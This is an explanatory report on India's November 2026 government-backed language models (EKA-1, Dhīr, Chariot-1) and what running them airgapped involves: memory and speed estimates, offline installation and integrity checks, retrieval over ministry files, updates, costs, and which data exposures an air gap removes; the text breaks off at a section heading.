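# Airgapped sovereign AI models for Indian defence and government use

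## The November 2026 releases and what "airgapped" and "sovereign" mean

An airgapped AI model runs on computers that have no connection to the internet or to any network joined to it. A sovereign AI model, in the strict sense, is one that a country can use, change and keep running without another country's permission. In November 2026, the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), released language models that Indian companies had trained with its support. On 3 November it launched EKA-1, from Soket AI, and Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B, from ZenteiQ. Officials and developers at the launch stressed that the models could work without an internet connection. On 26 November it launched Chariot-1, from Chariot Artificial Intelligence.

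A language model reads and writes text one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, often only part of a word. Training stores what the model learns in numbers called parameters, or weights, and a 26-billion-parameter model has 26 billion of them. Most people use models whose weights stay on a company's servers, so they send questions and receive answers over the internet. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a suitable computer can run the model without an internet connection, and all offline use depends on this. A model has "open weights" if its developer publishes them for anyone to download and run under a licence.

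### The IndiaAI Mission

The Indian cabinet approved the Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees), according to PIB, the government's press office. The money covers computing, models, datasets, applications, training and finance for startups. Computing is the expensive part for a company that wants to train a language model. In September 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said about 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI systems, were available in India, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India's Big AI Build*. The Mission works through 15 approved suppliers and pays part of the cost. By August 2026 it had approved 9.3 million hours of GPU time and 237 projects for subsidised computing, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026),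 a news agency report on a minister's reply in parliament.

The Mission began with four model teams and added eight, including ZenteiQ, in September 2025 (Upadhyay, 2025, *IndiaAI Names 8 Partners to Build Foundation AI Models*). In July 2026 Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that the government had picked 20 proposals, 12 for large language models and 8 for small ones. The applicants keep the intellectual property, so a ministry that wants to use one of these models relies on the developer's licence, like any other customer, even though public money helped pay for the training.

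BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, received ₹988.6 crore, about two thirds of a ₹1,500 crore allocation, according to The Tribune. Before the November releases, Sarvam AI had already released models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters under the same programme. The 105-billion-parameter model is larger than any of the November models and four times the size of EKA-1.

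### EKA-1, Dhīr and Chariot-1

Soket AI, a Bengaluru startup, built EKA-1 for mathematics, coding, reasoning and agentic work, in which a model plans a task and uses software tools to carry it out in several steps. It has 26.3 billion parameters, and Soket trained it on about 7.5 trillion tokens, according to Makhana Mornings' *India's new AI models put language coverage and offline use in focus* (2026). The model is sparse, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token. CFi.CN's *印度政府2700万重金支持 Soket本土AI模型突围* (2026), a summary on a Chinese finance portal, reports that about 3 billion are active and that the model has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including for profit.

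Reports give different counts of the model's languages, but the figures are probably compatible. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026), which follows the official statement, lists the 22 languages scheduled in India's constitution plus English. Webindia123's *MeitY unveils indigenous AI Models EKA-1, Dhr 2B and 5B* (2026), an ANI report of the same launch, gives more than 100. The larger count includes foreign languages and, according to Soket's December announcement, programming languages, so it is a poor guide to how many Indian languages the model handles. The count of 22 is more useful to a buyer in an Indian ministry, though it indicates only coverage, not quality.

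The date the weights became public matters more, because an offline installation needs a copy of them. ANI reported MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, as saying on 3 November that the models were accessible through AIKosh, the Mission's public catalogue of models and datasets. The official statement, as reported by IANS, was weaker. It described AIKosh as a platform through which the models "can be made accessible". On 1 December, Soket launched what Business Standard's *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI* (2026) called the open-weight version of EKA-1. So EKA-1, though announced in November, was most likely not yet open for general download that month. There is no such conflict for Dhīr, because ZenteiQ said at the launch that it was releasing the weights.

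The Mission led a $27 million seed round in Soket, joined by Bajaj Finance, Pennant Technologies, Finvolve and India Accelerator. Bipsiq's *Soket AI Raises $4 Million from Bajaj Finance and Pennant Technologies* (2026) had reported part of the private investment two weeks earlier. According to CFi.CN, about $6 million of the total is private investment, and the other $21 million is the government's contribution in computing and storage. Soket, a team of 20, had the use of 1,536 Nvidia H100 chips, enough to supply the 9.3 million GPU hours mentioned above in a little over eight months. The Mission presented EKA-1 to the public in November and by December was also Soket's lead investor, which is a reason to read its praise of the model with some care.

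ZenteiQ, also of Bengaluru, released two small models, Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B, with roughly 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. Both are mixture-of-experts models that ZenteiQ trained from scratch on Google's chips. They handle only text, in English and 10 Indian languages, and carry the Apache 2.0 licence. One compressed version of Dhīr 2B is a 1.21 GB file. ANI reported that technical documentation accompanied the weights, but Makhana Mornings found the full technical report still listed as forthcoming at launch.

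Chariot-1 consists of a language model and a text-to-speech model, covering English and 10 Indian languages. *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (Faisal, 2026) lists three sizes of the language model, with 10.7 billion, 1.7 billion and 745 million parameters. The title is wrong to call the models the first, because Sarvam released models earlier. Faisal also says that two Stanford alumni, Parth Sarthi and Suvrat Bhooshan, founded the company in 2026. That is hard to reconcile with MeitY's description of Chariot as one of the first four teams in the programme, since the Mission had chosen those four by September 2025. Either the founding date is wrong or the company took over an earlier team's place.

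Two pieces of Chariot's research are relevant to use outside large data centres. IndicShift is a shared alphabet that maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 letters. A tokeniser, the tool that cuts text into tokens, often breaks Indian words into many short pieces, and the model needs another step of computing for each piece. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported that Indian text needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens with IndicShift than with OpenAI's tokeniser, so a passage of 100 tokens might shrink to 40. Nested Training produces all three sizes of the model together, and reportedly trains them 62 per cent faster than making each one separately.

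### What officials and developers claimed about offline use

Krishnan made the broadest claim. He said on 3 November that the new models could run in airgapped environments and that this would open up enterprise AI (AI inside companies and other organisations), which "thus far hasn't really taken off" in India. He did not mention the armed forces in the remarks ANI quoted. Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (2026) put the airgap claim in its headline.

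ANI listed on-premises, private cloud and airgapped settings for EKA-1. At the launch, Soket's chief executive, Abhishek Upperwal, described a model tailored to Indian banking, financial services and cybersecurity. In December, Soket added defence, information technology and legal services to these sectors and said it was developing EKA-1 for "critical information infrastructure", the Indian legal term for computer systems whose failure would gravely harm the country (Evertiq, *Soket AI raises $27M seed round to build frontier AI from India*, 2026). These are intended uses. CFi.CN reported that Soket was working with organisations in defence, banking and financial technology but had no paying customers yet.

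The claims for Dhīr were more specific. According to the official account, it answers questions from an organisation's own documents, retrieves knowledge and supports services to citizens across defence, government, industry and education, "particularly in low-connectivity or sensitive environments". ZenteiQ's chief executive, Professor Sashikumar, added that the models run on mobile phones without the cloud, so users keep their data on their own devices. ANI qualified this slightly, reporting that the models run on tested mobile hardware.

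MeitY made no airgap claim for Chariot-1. It mentioned data centres, laptops, smartphones and edge devices (small computers near the source of the data, such as a camera or a factory machine). IANS described IndicShift as open source but reported neither a licence for the model nor a release of its weights. No outside organisation could run Chariot-1 behind an air gap without the weights, however small the model is.

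These statements all describe what the models can do. No report of the launches names an organisation that was already running one on an isolated network.

### From the cloud to the air gap

"Offline", "on-premises", "on-device" and "airgapped" were used almost interchangeably around the launch, and they mean different things.

| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Connection to the internet |
|---|---|---|
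| Public cloud | A provider's data centre, which many customers share | Always; every question and answer crosses it |
| Private cloud | Computers reserved for one organisation, either its own or a provider's | Usually, though often through a restricted link |
| On-premises | Hardware in the organisation's own buildings | Possible |
| On-device | A single phone, laptop or similar machine | Possible |
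| Airgapped | Any hardware inside an isolated network | None; data crosses only by a controlled manual transfer or a one-way link |

When an organisation moves from the public cloud to its own machines, fewer outsiders handle its data, but the machines may still be connected to the internet. If a ministry runs EKA-1 on a server in its basement and that server fetches software updates from the internet every night, the system is on-premises but not airgapped. An officer might use Dhīr 2B offline on a phone in a valley with no signal, but when the phone later joins a mobile network, another app on it could send out whatever the officer typed.

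An air gap is a property of the network, not the model, so a developer can truthfully claim only that its model needs no connection. This means that the customer gets the weights, and the software that runs them does not have to contact the developer's servers for permission or for part of the work. Any open-weight model can meet that condition if the customer has large enough hardware. The claim made at the November launch is therefore believable but rather modest, because it places EKA-1 and Dhīr in a large class of models, most of them foreign.

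### Three uses of the word "sovereign"

Indian officials use "sovereign" in at least three ways, and often without saying which.

"Sovereign" sometimes refers to a model's origin. In a reply to parliament, reported in ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), Vaishnaw referred to "indigenous sovereign model proposals", where "sovereign" adds little to "indigenous". Models can also be Indian in origin to different degrees. Two Indian firms, DheeYantra and NxtGen, built Dhee-NxtGen-Qwen3-Indic, a model for 14 Indian languages, on the architecture of Qwen3-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Featherless AI's *dhee-nxtgen-qwen3-indic* (2026). Soket and ZenteiQ make a stronger claim to Indian origin, because they say they trained their models from scratch.

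Sometimes "sovereign" refers to location. BHASHINI, the government's language-translation platform, moved entirely onto Indian cloud and GPU infrastructure. NeGD, the ministry's e-governance division, said the benefit was keeping datasets, models and citizens' interactions within India's jurisdiction. A service like this can be hosted entirely in India and still be online all day, as it is meant to be.

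The most demanding use of "sovereign" refers to control. Upperwal came close to this meaning in December when, as Evertiq reported, he tied a country's future autonomy to whether it can "build and control its own intelligence". Such control requires a copy of the weights, a licence that nobody abroad can withdraw, and people who can repair and retrain the model. It also requires chips, for which Indian developers rely on American suppliers.

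A model can be airgapped without being sovereign. Inkling is an open-weight model from Thinking Machines, an American startup founded by Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI, which pitched it as something developers could shape for their own needs, according to IBM's *Inkling adds another name to open-weight AI*. An Indian agency could copy Inkling onto an isolated server tomorrow. The installation would be as airgapped as one with EKA-1, and the model would still be American. (By the test of control the answer is less clear, because a permissive licence gives an Indian user most of the same freedoms. A closed foreign model, installed on a sealed machine under a contract that expires, would fail that test outright.)

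Conversely, Sarvam's models are sovereign, but many people use them without an air gap. Sarvam trained these Indian models on GPUs provided under the Mission, and many users reach them through its Indus chatbot app or developer interface, according to CIOL, an Indian technology publication. Because the weights are free to download, another organisation could run the same models in isolation.

### Why the launch stressed offline use

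The people at the launch gave three reasons. Sashikumar cited privacy and security, since data that stays on the device does not pass through anyone else's servers. The official statement on Dhīr cited places with poor connectivity. Krishnan said indigenous models strengthen India's technological and strategic autonomy, and PIB describes the whole programme in the same terms.

The launch statements did not separate the reasons for running a model locally from the reason for having it under Indian control. Privacy and poor connectivity justify running a model locally, but a foreign open-weight model on the same laptop would meet those needs just as well. Strategic autonomy is a reason for Indian control, even if the model runs in an ordinary Indian data centre with a fast internet link. A model that is both airgapped and Indian is justified only for users with both needs, such as a military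 network that must stay isolated and whose owners will not rely on a foreign developer.

There is probably a commercial reason too, though no official or developer gave it. On the open internet a customer can choose between EKA-1 and the strongest models in the world, and a 26-billion-parameter model from a team of 20 will seldom win that comparison. Krishnan has argued that an Indian foundation model must compete globally to succeed, in an interview with Choudhury and Tripathi, *MeitY Secretary S Krishnan*. An airgapped customer has fewer options because it cannot use models offered only through the cloud. Small models are also at less of a disadvantage there, since every model has to fit on local hardware. Krishnan's remark about enterprise AI fits this reading, because he presented the air gap as a way into a market that had not yet opened. Soket's history fits it too. The company spent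 two years looking for venture capital while most investors preferred applications and doubted that Indian base models could succeed, CFi.CN reported. It now concentrates on fields with strict data-security needs.

Soket's plans count somewhat against this. It intends to release a 120-billion-parameter model in early 2027 and to attempt a trillion-parameter model later that year, which suggests it is not content with a sheltered niche. The niche is also poorly sheltered, because an air gap keeps out foreign cloud services but not foreign open-weight models.

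## How a language model is installed, run and updated without a network

To let its officers query their files with EKA-1 on a server with no internet connection, a ministry's staff must choose a large enough machine, download the weights and software on a separate online computer, and carry them to the server. They must then maintain the system for years without the developer logging in to help. A cloud provider does nearly all of this for its customers.

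### How much memory the weights need

The choice of machine comes first, because it decides which version of the model to download. A computer runs a model by loading the weights into memory, and the space they take is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish a model's weights at 16 bits each. At that size, EKA-1's 26.3 billion parameters need about 52.6 GB of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. Quantisation reduces the memory needed by rounding each weight to one of a smaller set of values, such as the 16 that four bits can represent instead of the 65,536 that 16 bits can. EKA-1 needs 26.3 GB at 8 bits per weight and about 13.2 GB at 4.

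"Four-bit" model files are somewhat larger than four bits per weight would imply, because the software also stores scaling factors for blocks of weights and often keeps the more sensitive parts at higher precision. eulogik's *Bharat Tiny LLM GGUF*, a small Hindi model, takes about 3.55 GB at 16 bits and 1.06 GB in its four-bit version, or 4.8 bits per weight. ZenteiQ's Dhīr 2B file is 1.21 GB, whereas two billion parameters at exactly four bits would take 1 GB. At 4.8 bits per weight, EKA-1 would need nearly 16 GB, leaving almost no spare memory on a 16 GB graphics card.

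Rounding a model's weights reduces its accuracy, but the loss can be small. Syzygy Research's *Majorana 1* is a compressed version of Inkling-2-Mini, whose text part has 26.07 billion parameters, almost as many as EKA-1. Compression reduced the model from 18.89 GB to 5.59 GB, an average of 1.716 bits per weight. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, the compressed model scored 76.54 and the original scored 79.01. But Syzygy Research was testing its own product, on 54 tasks with three attempts at each, and a good command-line score is weak evidence that the model works well in Tamil or Odia. A ministry would have to test the compressed file it plans to use in the languages its officers write.

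### Mixture-of-experts and the speed limit

A token passes through EKA-1's 52 layers one after another. According to Soket AI's *EKA-1 Technical Report*, 23 of those layers each contain 128 separate blocks of weights, known as experts, and a small router picks 6 of the 128 for each token. As a result only about 3.6 billion of the 26.3 billion parameters do any work on a given token. (The figure of 3 billion in CFi.CN's account was a little low.)

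This design, mixture-of-experts, normally saves no memory, since the next token may call on any of the experts. MindStudio, a software vendor, makes the point with a model of 36 billion parameters that uses 4 billion at a time: at 16 bits it still needs 70 to 72 GB. What the design saves is reading. To write one token, the processor must read every active weight out of memory, and when a machine serves a single user, that reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. This gives an upper limit on speed:

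tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

Faisal reports that the largest Chariot-1 model has 4 billion active parameters. At 4 bits each, a laptop must read 2 GB of weights per token, so one whose memory delivers 100 GB a second could generate at most about 50 tokens a second. EKA-1 needs two and a half times as much memory as Chariot-1 but could run slightly faster, at up to about 56 tokens a second, because it reads only 1.8 GB per token. If it used all its weights for every token, the limit would fall below 8.

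Muse Spark Open, at the other end of the range, has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents it as a model for a desktop computer, Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio.

| Model | Total parameters | Active | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Speed limit at 4 bits and 100 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
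| Chariot-1, largest | 10.7 billion | 4 billion | 21.4 GB | 10.7 GB | 5.4 GB | 50 tokens/s |
| EKA-1 | 26.3 billion | 3.6 billion | 52.6 GB | 26.3 GB | 13.2 GB | 56 tokens/s |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | 1,632 GB | 816 GB | 408 GB | 5 tokens/s |

Actual speeds are lower, because files average more than four bits and the software has other work to do.

Some models can run without holding all their experts in memory. *SmallThinker* (2025), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Zenergize AI, describes a 21-billion-parameter model that runs in 8 GB, less than its four-bit weights would fill. The software keeps the busiest experts in memory and leaves the others on disk, which helps because 70 to 80 per cent of the experts were active less than 14 per cent of the time. Disks are slow, so the designers moved the router earlier in each layer, where it picks the experts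 while the processor is still working on the previous step. The model wrote more than 20 tokens a second on ordinary consumer processors with no graphics chip. The gain depends on building a model this way from the start. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of similar size without these features, ran up to 86 times slower in the same comparison, so a buyer of EKA-1 should plan to hold all of it in memory.

A shared server reads less data per token because it can read a weight once and use it for every waiting request. If 100 requests each drew 6 of 128 experts at random, about 99 per cent of the experts would be in use at every step, and the server would have to read almost all of the 13.2 GB. But that one pass would produce 100 tokens, so the server would read 0.13 GB per token, a fourteenth of what it reads for a lone user. With enough simultaneous requests, the speed of computation limits output instead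 of the speed of reading weights.

### Three sizes from one training run

A ministry may want the same assistant on a server in Delhi, on inspectors' laptops and on phones in the field. Chariot's Nested Training is meant for that case. It produces three models together, which at 4 bits would take about 5.4 GB, 0.85 GB and 0.37 GB.

The launch coverage does not explain the method in detail. Usually, the small model is a part of the large one. At each training step, the developer measures the errors of the full model and of the smaller parts, then adjusts the shared weights so that each part also works alone. IANS reported a 62 per cent gain in training speed, which, taken literally, means the joint run takes about 38 per cent less time (1 ÷ 1.62 ≈ 0.62). If the figure refers to time saved, the gain is larger. The models also use Mixture of Vocabularies, which divides the list of possible tokens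 into 11 groups and scores only the relevant group. Faisal says this makes training 38 per cent faster.

The savings go to Chariot, and users get a smaller benefit. The three models probably split text the same way and behave alike, so a user's staff can build one application for all of them. Staff would still have to test each size, because the smallest model has a fourteenth of the largest one's parameters and will get more answers wrong.

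### The memory that conversations take

Weights are a fixed cost. Conversations add to it as they grow, because the model stores some numbers about every earlier token to avoid working them out again. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. In a conventional model its size is:

cache in bytes = 2 × attention layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

Attention layers are the layers that use earlier text, and heads are parallel parts of such a layer. The 2 is there because each head stores a key and a value for every token. The key is used to find relevant tokens, and the value holds the information drawn from them. A model with 48 attention layers, 8 heads and 128 numbers per head, at two bytes a number, would store 192 KiB per token. A conversation of 64K tokens, roughly 50,000 English words, would then fill 12 GiB (a GiB is about 1.07 GB), and each additional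 user with a conversation that long would need another 12 GiB. Such figures are realistic. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 252 KiB per token, which it rates as high, for one model of November 2026.

EKA-1 needs far less cache memory. Only 6 of its 52 layers use attention, and each stores one compressed set of 320 numbers per token instead of full keys and values. At two bytes per number, this takes 3,840 bytes per token, or 0.23 GiB for 64K tokens. Another 23 layers, of a type called Mamba-2, keep a running summary whose size doesn't grow with the text. Soket AI puts the total at about 0.26 GiB. If a hundred officers each had a 64K-token conversation open, the cache would take 26 GiB on EKA-1 and 1,200 GiB on the conventional model above.

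This is the best technical case for running EKA-1 on local hardware. With 8-bit weights and a hundred long conversations, it needs about 54 GB, which fits on one 80 GB graphics processor. With 16-bit weights, the total just passes 80 GB, and the ministry would have to buy a second processor. However, foreign developers have also built models that need little cache memory. According to the model page *Solar Open2 250B*, only 12 of the 48 layers in that English, Korean and Japanese model keep a cache, which cuts the memory for long texts to about a quarter. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* presents Soofi S, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token and has a cache that hardly grows.

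### Download, checking and transfer

Once the ministry has chosen the machine, it can download EKA-1. The government's catalogue, AIKosh (2026), lists the model as EKA-1-26B, and Soket also publishes it on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models. Besides the weights, the ministry needs the tokeniser, the configuration files, a program to serve the model, drivers for the graphics processor and every smaller package on which these depend. For long tasks with many steps, the ministry could add LOOP, which Evertiq describes as Soket's open-source software for such work.

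Staff can easily overlook a required component, because the usual tools download missing ones automatically. The instructions for Liquid AI's *LFM3-1.7B-GGUF*, a small model that runs on laptops, are typical. One command installs the serving program from a website, and the next gives that program the model's name so that it downloads the model. Both commands fail on an isolated machine. Staff can find missing components beforehand by installing everything on a second computer of the same type, unplugging its network cable, restarting it and checking what fails.

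Staff then check the download by computing its hash and comparing it with the one the developer published. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash. A match rules out a damaged download but not a swapped file, since an intruder who can replace the weights on a website can usually replace the hash beside them. The ministry should therefore get the hash from Soket by another route. A digital signature is stronger evidence because only the holder of the developer's secret key can produce it, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the ministry compresses the weights itself, the old hash no longer applies, and staff must record a new one.

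The next step is to scan the files for ordinary viruses and for code packaged with the model. One common file format, safetensors, stores only numbers and labels, but some older formats can run commands as they load. Many models also come with Python files. AIKosh tags one of Sarvam's models "custom_code", and the instructions for ai-sage's *Giga-Embeddings-instruct-10B-A1.8B-0826*, a Russian model, turn on a setting that lets the computer run any code supplied on the model's page. A programmer can review such files before they cross the air gap, but nobody can review 26 billion weights that way, and a model that someone has tampered with can still pass all these checks.

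Moving the model to the isolated side is quick. Staff can use a drive, a write-once disc or a one-way link, often called a data diode, whose hardware can send signals in only one direction. The four-bit version of EKA-1 fits on a single 25 GB Blu-ray disc, but the 16-bit version is slightly too big for a 50 GB one. A one-way link running at a gigabit a second would carry the 16-bit version in about seven minutes. The sender gets no confirmation over such a link that the file arrived intact, so staff on the isolated side must compute the hash again. Drives and discs can also carry in malware, which is a reason to use each only once.

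### Installing and serving

The serving program must support the model's design, and support for a new design may take time to arrive. Soket AI tested EKA-1 on vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving programs, but left out SGLang results for another model, Param2-17B, because SGLang could not run it natively. A ministry that has not rehearsed the installation discovers this kind of problem only after transferring the model to the offline system, where it cannot download the next release directly as an online user would.

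Staff then direct the program to the local copy of the weights, turn off any feature that tries to contact an outside server, and open the service to officers' browsers over the internal network. The quality of the output also depends on settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. eulogik warns that the model on which its Hindi model is built produces garbled text in the wrong script at high temperatures, and recommends a setting of about 0.3. A ministry that copied the weights without this advice might conclude that the model could not write Hindi.

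In Soket AI's own tests of an intermediate version of EKA-1, the clearest result was the model's speed when handling many requests at once. With 100 simultaneous requests, the time per token rose by only 23 per cent as answers grew from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, EKA-1 produced 3.0 to 3.2 times as many tokens per second as Sarvam's 30-billion-parameter model. EKA-1's small cache makes this result credible, but the advantage will be smaller for officers who want half-page answers.

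### Retrieval: searching a ministry's files

Officers will mostly ask about orders and files that no developer had for training. Retrieval finds relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The Indian models need this help. Makhana Mornings found that ZenteiQ describes recall of facts without supporting text as a weak area for Dhīr, and that it recommends authoritative reference material and human review for anything consequential. EKA-1 scored 86.0 on XQuAD-IN, where the model receives a passage containing the answer to each question, and 49.9 on MILU, an exam in Indian languages that it must answer from its own weights. The two tests differ in other ways too, so the passages may not explain the whole gap.

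In an invented example, an officer asks in Hindi how much a regional office may spend on hired vehicles without the finance division's approval. A 2019 order set the limit at ₹50,000, and a 2024 amendment raised it to ₹1 lakh (₹100,000).

Dhīr accepts only text, and old orders are often scans, so a separate program must first recognise the characters. If a stamp covers part of a number, the program may read ₹50,000 as ₹5,000, and no later step will correct the error.

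Software then splits each document into passages of a few hundred words, usually with some overlap. A badly placed split can separate a spending limit from the exception in the next paragraph, or a table from its heading.

To index the passages, a second model, called an embedding model, turns each one into a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The example program that ai-sage provides compares four Russian sentences with one another, including ones that mean "this is a happy person" and "today is a sunny day", and returns a four-by-four table of similarity scores. A ministry's index stays small, since a million passages with 1,024 numbers each, at four bytes a number, take about 4 GB. Language is more likely to cause trouble, because the embedding model has to match a question in Hindi with an order in English, and many such models do that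 poorly. The index should also record each passage's file number, its date and who may read it. Without a record of who may read each passage, an officer could receive text from files that he has no right to open.

When the question arrives, the embedding model turns it into numbers too, and the software fetches the closest passages, say five. Many systems add a keyword search, which does better with file numbers and names. Here the search easily finds the 2019 order. But the amendment, in the usual style of such documents, reads "in paragraph 4, for 'fifty thousand' substitute 'one lakh'". It does not mention vehicles, so the search misses it.

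Finally, the software gives EKA-1 the passages and the question, with an instruction to answer only from the passages and to cite them. Models sometimes fill a gap from memory anyway, or cite a passage that does not support the claim. Here EKA-1 follows the instruction and correctly cites the 2019 order for its answer of ₹50,000, but that answer is two years out of date. The officer would not catch the error by checking the citation, because the order does give that figure. Someone can prevent this by linking each amendment to its parent order when adding the files to the index, which is work for a records clerk more than for a programmer.

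If the search finds the right passage for 90 per cent of questions, and the model answers correctly from the right passage 90 per cent of the time, officers get a sound answer 81 per cent of the time. Staff can tell which step to fix by measuring the two rates separately. Software for this kind of system is available on AIKosh, which lists a script called "RAG Engine" that answers questions from documents, although its page showed 22 views and no downloads.

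### Logs, monitoring and updates

Soket cannot monitor a model behind an air gap for crashes, slowdowns or odd answers, as a cloud provider can, so the ministry needs to keep its own log of who asked what, which passages the search returned, which version of the model answered, and what the answer was. This log becomes one of the ministry's more sensitive files because it shows what every officer has been trying to find out. If staff want Soket's help with a fault, they must either have the relevant entries cleared for release or describe the problem in general terms.

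Monitoring also requires a fixed set of questions with known answers, which staff rerun after every change. The set has to be fairly large, because with 200 questions and a true accuracy of 90 per cent, chance can move the score by about 4 points either way, and a real loss of 2 points would pass unnoticed.

The model's general knowledge stops at the date of its training data. Retrieval makes up for this with the ministry's own documents, provided they are indexed. Orders written inside the isolated network can be indexed at once. Court rulings, gazette notices and other ministries' circulars have to be transferred across the air gap, so with a weekly transfer the system's legal information may be seven days out of date. Outdated background knowledge is harder to correct, because a model trained on a department's old name may go on using it even when the retrieved passage has the new one.

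Developers regularly fix security flaws in operating systems, drivers and serving programs, and each fix has to go through the same download, checks and transfer across the air gap as the original software. A ministry that does this once a month will run with publicly known flaws for up to a month, plus the time it spends on tests. The tests are worth the delay because a new driver can stop an old serving program from starting, and no technician can log in from outside to fix it. The ministry can run these tests on the rehearsal computer.

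EKA-1 may soon be replaced. The released version has had only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Soket AI is still training the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, and will publish scores for agentic work and safety when that training ends. A ministry that installed EKA-1 in December 2026 would therefore be running an early version with no published safety results. The 120-billion-parameter model that Soket plans for early 2027 would need 60 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter and 240 GB at 16 bits, so a server with just enough memory for EKA-1 might not hold it.

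Before replacing any model, staff should run the old and new ones side by side on the test questions. They should switch only if the new model does at least as well, and keep the old weights in case they need to switch back. Replacing the embedding model takes more work, because the new model's numbers cannot be compared with the old one's, so staff must index the entire archive again.

### What it costs to run

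The usual measure is the cost of a million tokens:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ millions of tokens served per hour

Vergnes (2026), in *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, rented eight Nvidia B200 chips for 43 hours for $998, a recent market price of $2.90 per chip per hour. A ministry with an air gap would buy its machine, but the rent is a fair estimate of its hourly cost because it has to cover the purchase, power, cooling and the owner's profit. This example assumes that one such chip runs EKA-1 and can write 2,000 tokens a second for all users together, and it counts only the tokens the model writes.

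| Use | Tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full load, day and night | 7.2 million | $0.40 |
| One tenth of full load | 0.72 million | $4.03 |
| 200 officers, 20 answers a day each, 500 tokens per answer | 0.083 million | $34.80 |

The 200 officers use just over 1 per cent of the machine's capacity, so each token costs 87 times as much as it would at full load. A cloud provider avoids this by filling idle hours with other customers' work, which an isolated server cannot do. Even so, the machine costs only about $70 a day, or 35 cents per officer, and a spare in case of breakdown would double that. The people who carry the discs, test the patches and link the amendments would almost certainly cost more than the machine.

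Low use also weakens one selling point of Indian models, which is that they need fewer tokens for Indian languages. Soket AI reports that EKA-1's tokeniser needs 69 per cent fewer tokens than Qwen3's on the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, and 5 per cent fewer than the tokeniser of Sarvam's largest model. At the same cost per token, a page of Hindi on a busy server would cost less than a third of what it costs with Qwen3's tokeniser. But if the server sits idle 99 per cent of the time, the ministry pays the same $70 with either tokeniser, and the more efficient one only gets the officer the answer sooner.

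## What an air gap protects, and what still gets through

If an officer pastes three pages of an unpublished cabinet note into a foreign company's chatbot and asks for a summary, several groups of people outside the ministry could read the note. An air-gapped model shuts them out, which is the data-security case for using one. But a server in the ministry's own building with an ordinary internet connection mostly shuts them out too, so the benefit of the air gap itself is only the protection it adds beyond such a server.

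### From the officer's keyboard to a foreign court

Encryption protects the note while it crosses the internet. Someone tapping the line can see when the ministry contacts the chatbot company and roughly how much data it sends, but cannot read the words. The protection normally ends at the company's data centre, because the model needs readable text. The company may keep the question and answer in its logs to trace faults or catch misuse. The contract sets how long the company keeps them, but the ministry cannot easily check that it deletes them on time.

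Engineers who repair a chatbot service may be able to read its logs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*, reported that Microsoft was giving EU partners oversight of its engineers' access, which implies that the engineers have some. A chatbot company also often rents its computers from another firm and may pay a third to handle support, and each firm can hold copies of the logs under its own rules.

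Foreign courts can order these companies to hand over whatever data they hold. The main American law on this is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which Congress passed while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over emails it stored in Ireland. The resulting section of the US code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (govinfo), obliges a provider to disclose customers' data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire, 2020) explains that the test is now whether the provider controls the data, instead of where the data is stored. If an American company runs the chatbot from a data centre in Mumbai, an American court can still order it to disclose the officer's note.

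American officials need legal process to obtain data under the Act, and for messages stored for 180 days or less they need a warrant, according to govinfo's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*. Officials would therefore use the Act to get a ministry's files mainly in a criminal investigation. Intelligence agencies work under other laws. The American government has shown no sign of giving up this power. On 23 November 2026 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, sent a cable telling US diplomats to counter foreign concerns about the Act, according to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026).

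If the ministry runs the model itself, the developer never receives the note and so cannot hand it over. This is true of both EKA-1 and an American open-weight model, even if the server is online, as long as the developer has no remote access to it.

| Exposure | Ministry's own server, online | Ministry's own server, airgapped |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs, staff and subcontractors | Removed, unless a supplier has remote access | Removed |
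| Foreign court orders to the provider | Removed, if the provider holds no copy | Removed |
| Break-in over the internet | Remains | Removed, if the isolation is real |
| Malware on drives and discs | Remains | Remains, and becomes the main way in |
| Insiders and visiting technicians | Remains | Remains |
| Compromised suppliers | Remains | Remains, but stolen data is harder to send out |
| Prompt injection | Remains | Remains, but stolen data is harder to send out |
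| Retrieval that ignores clearances | Remains | Remains |

The air gap itself mainly protects against break-ins over the internet. That is a large gain, because attackers can attempt them from anywhere with few resources.

### What attackers have carried across

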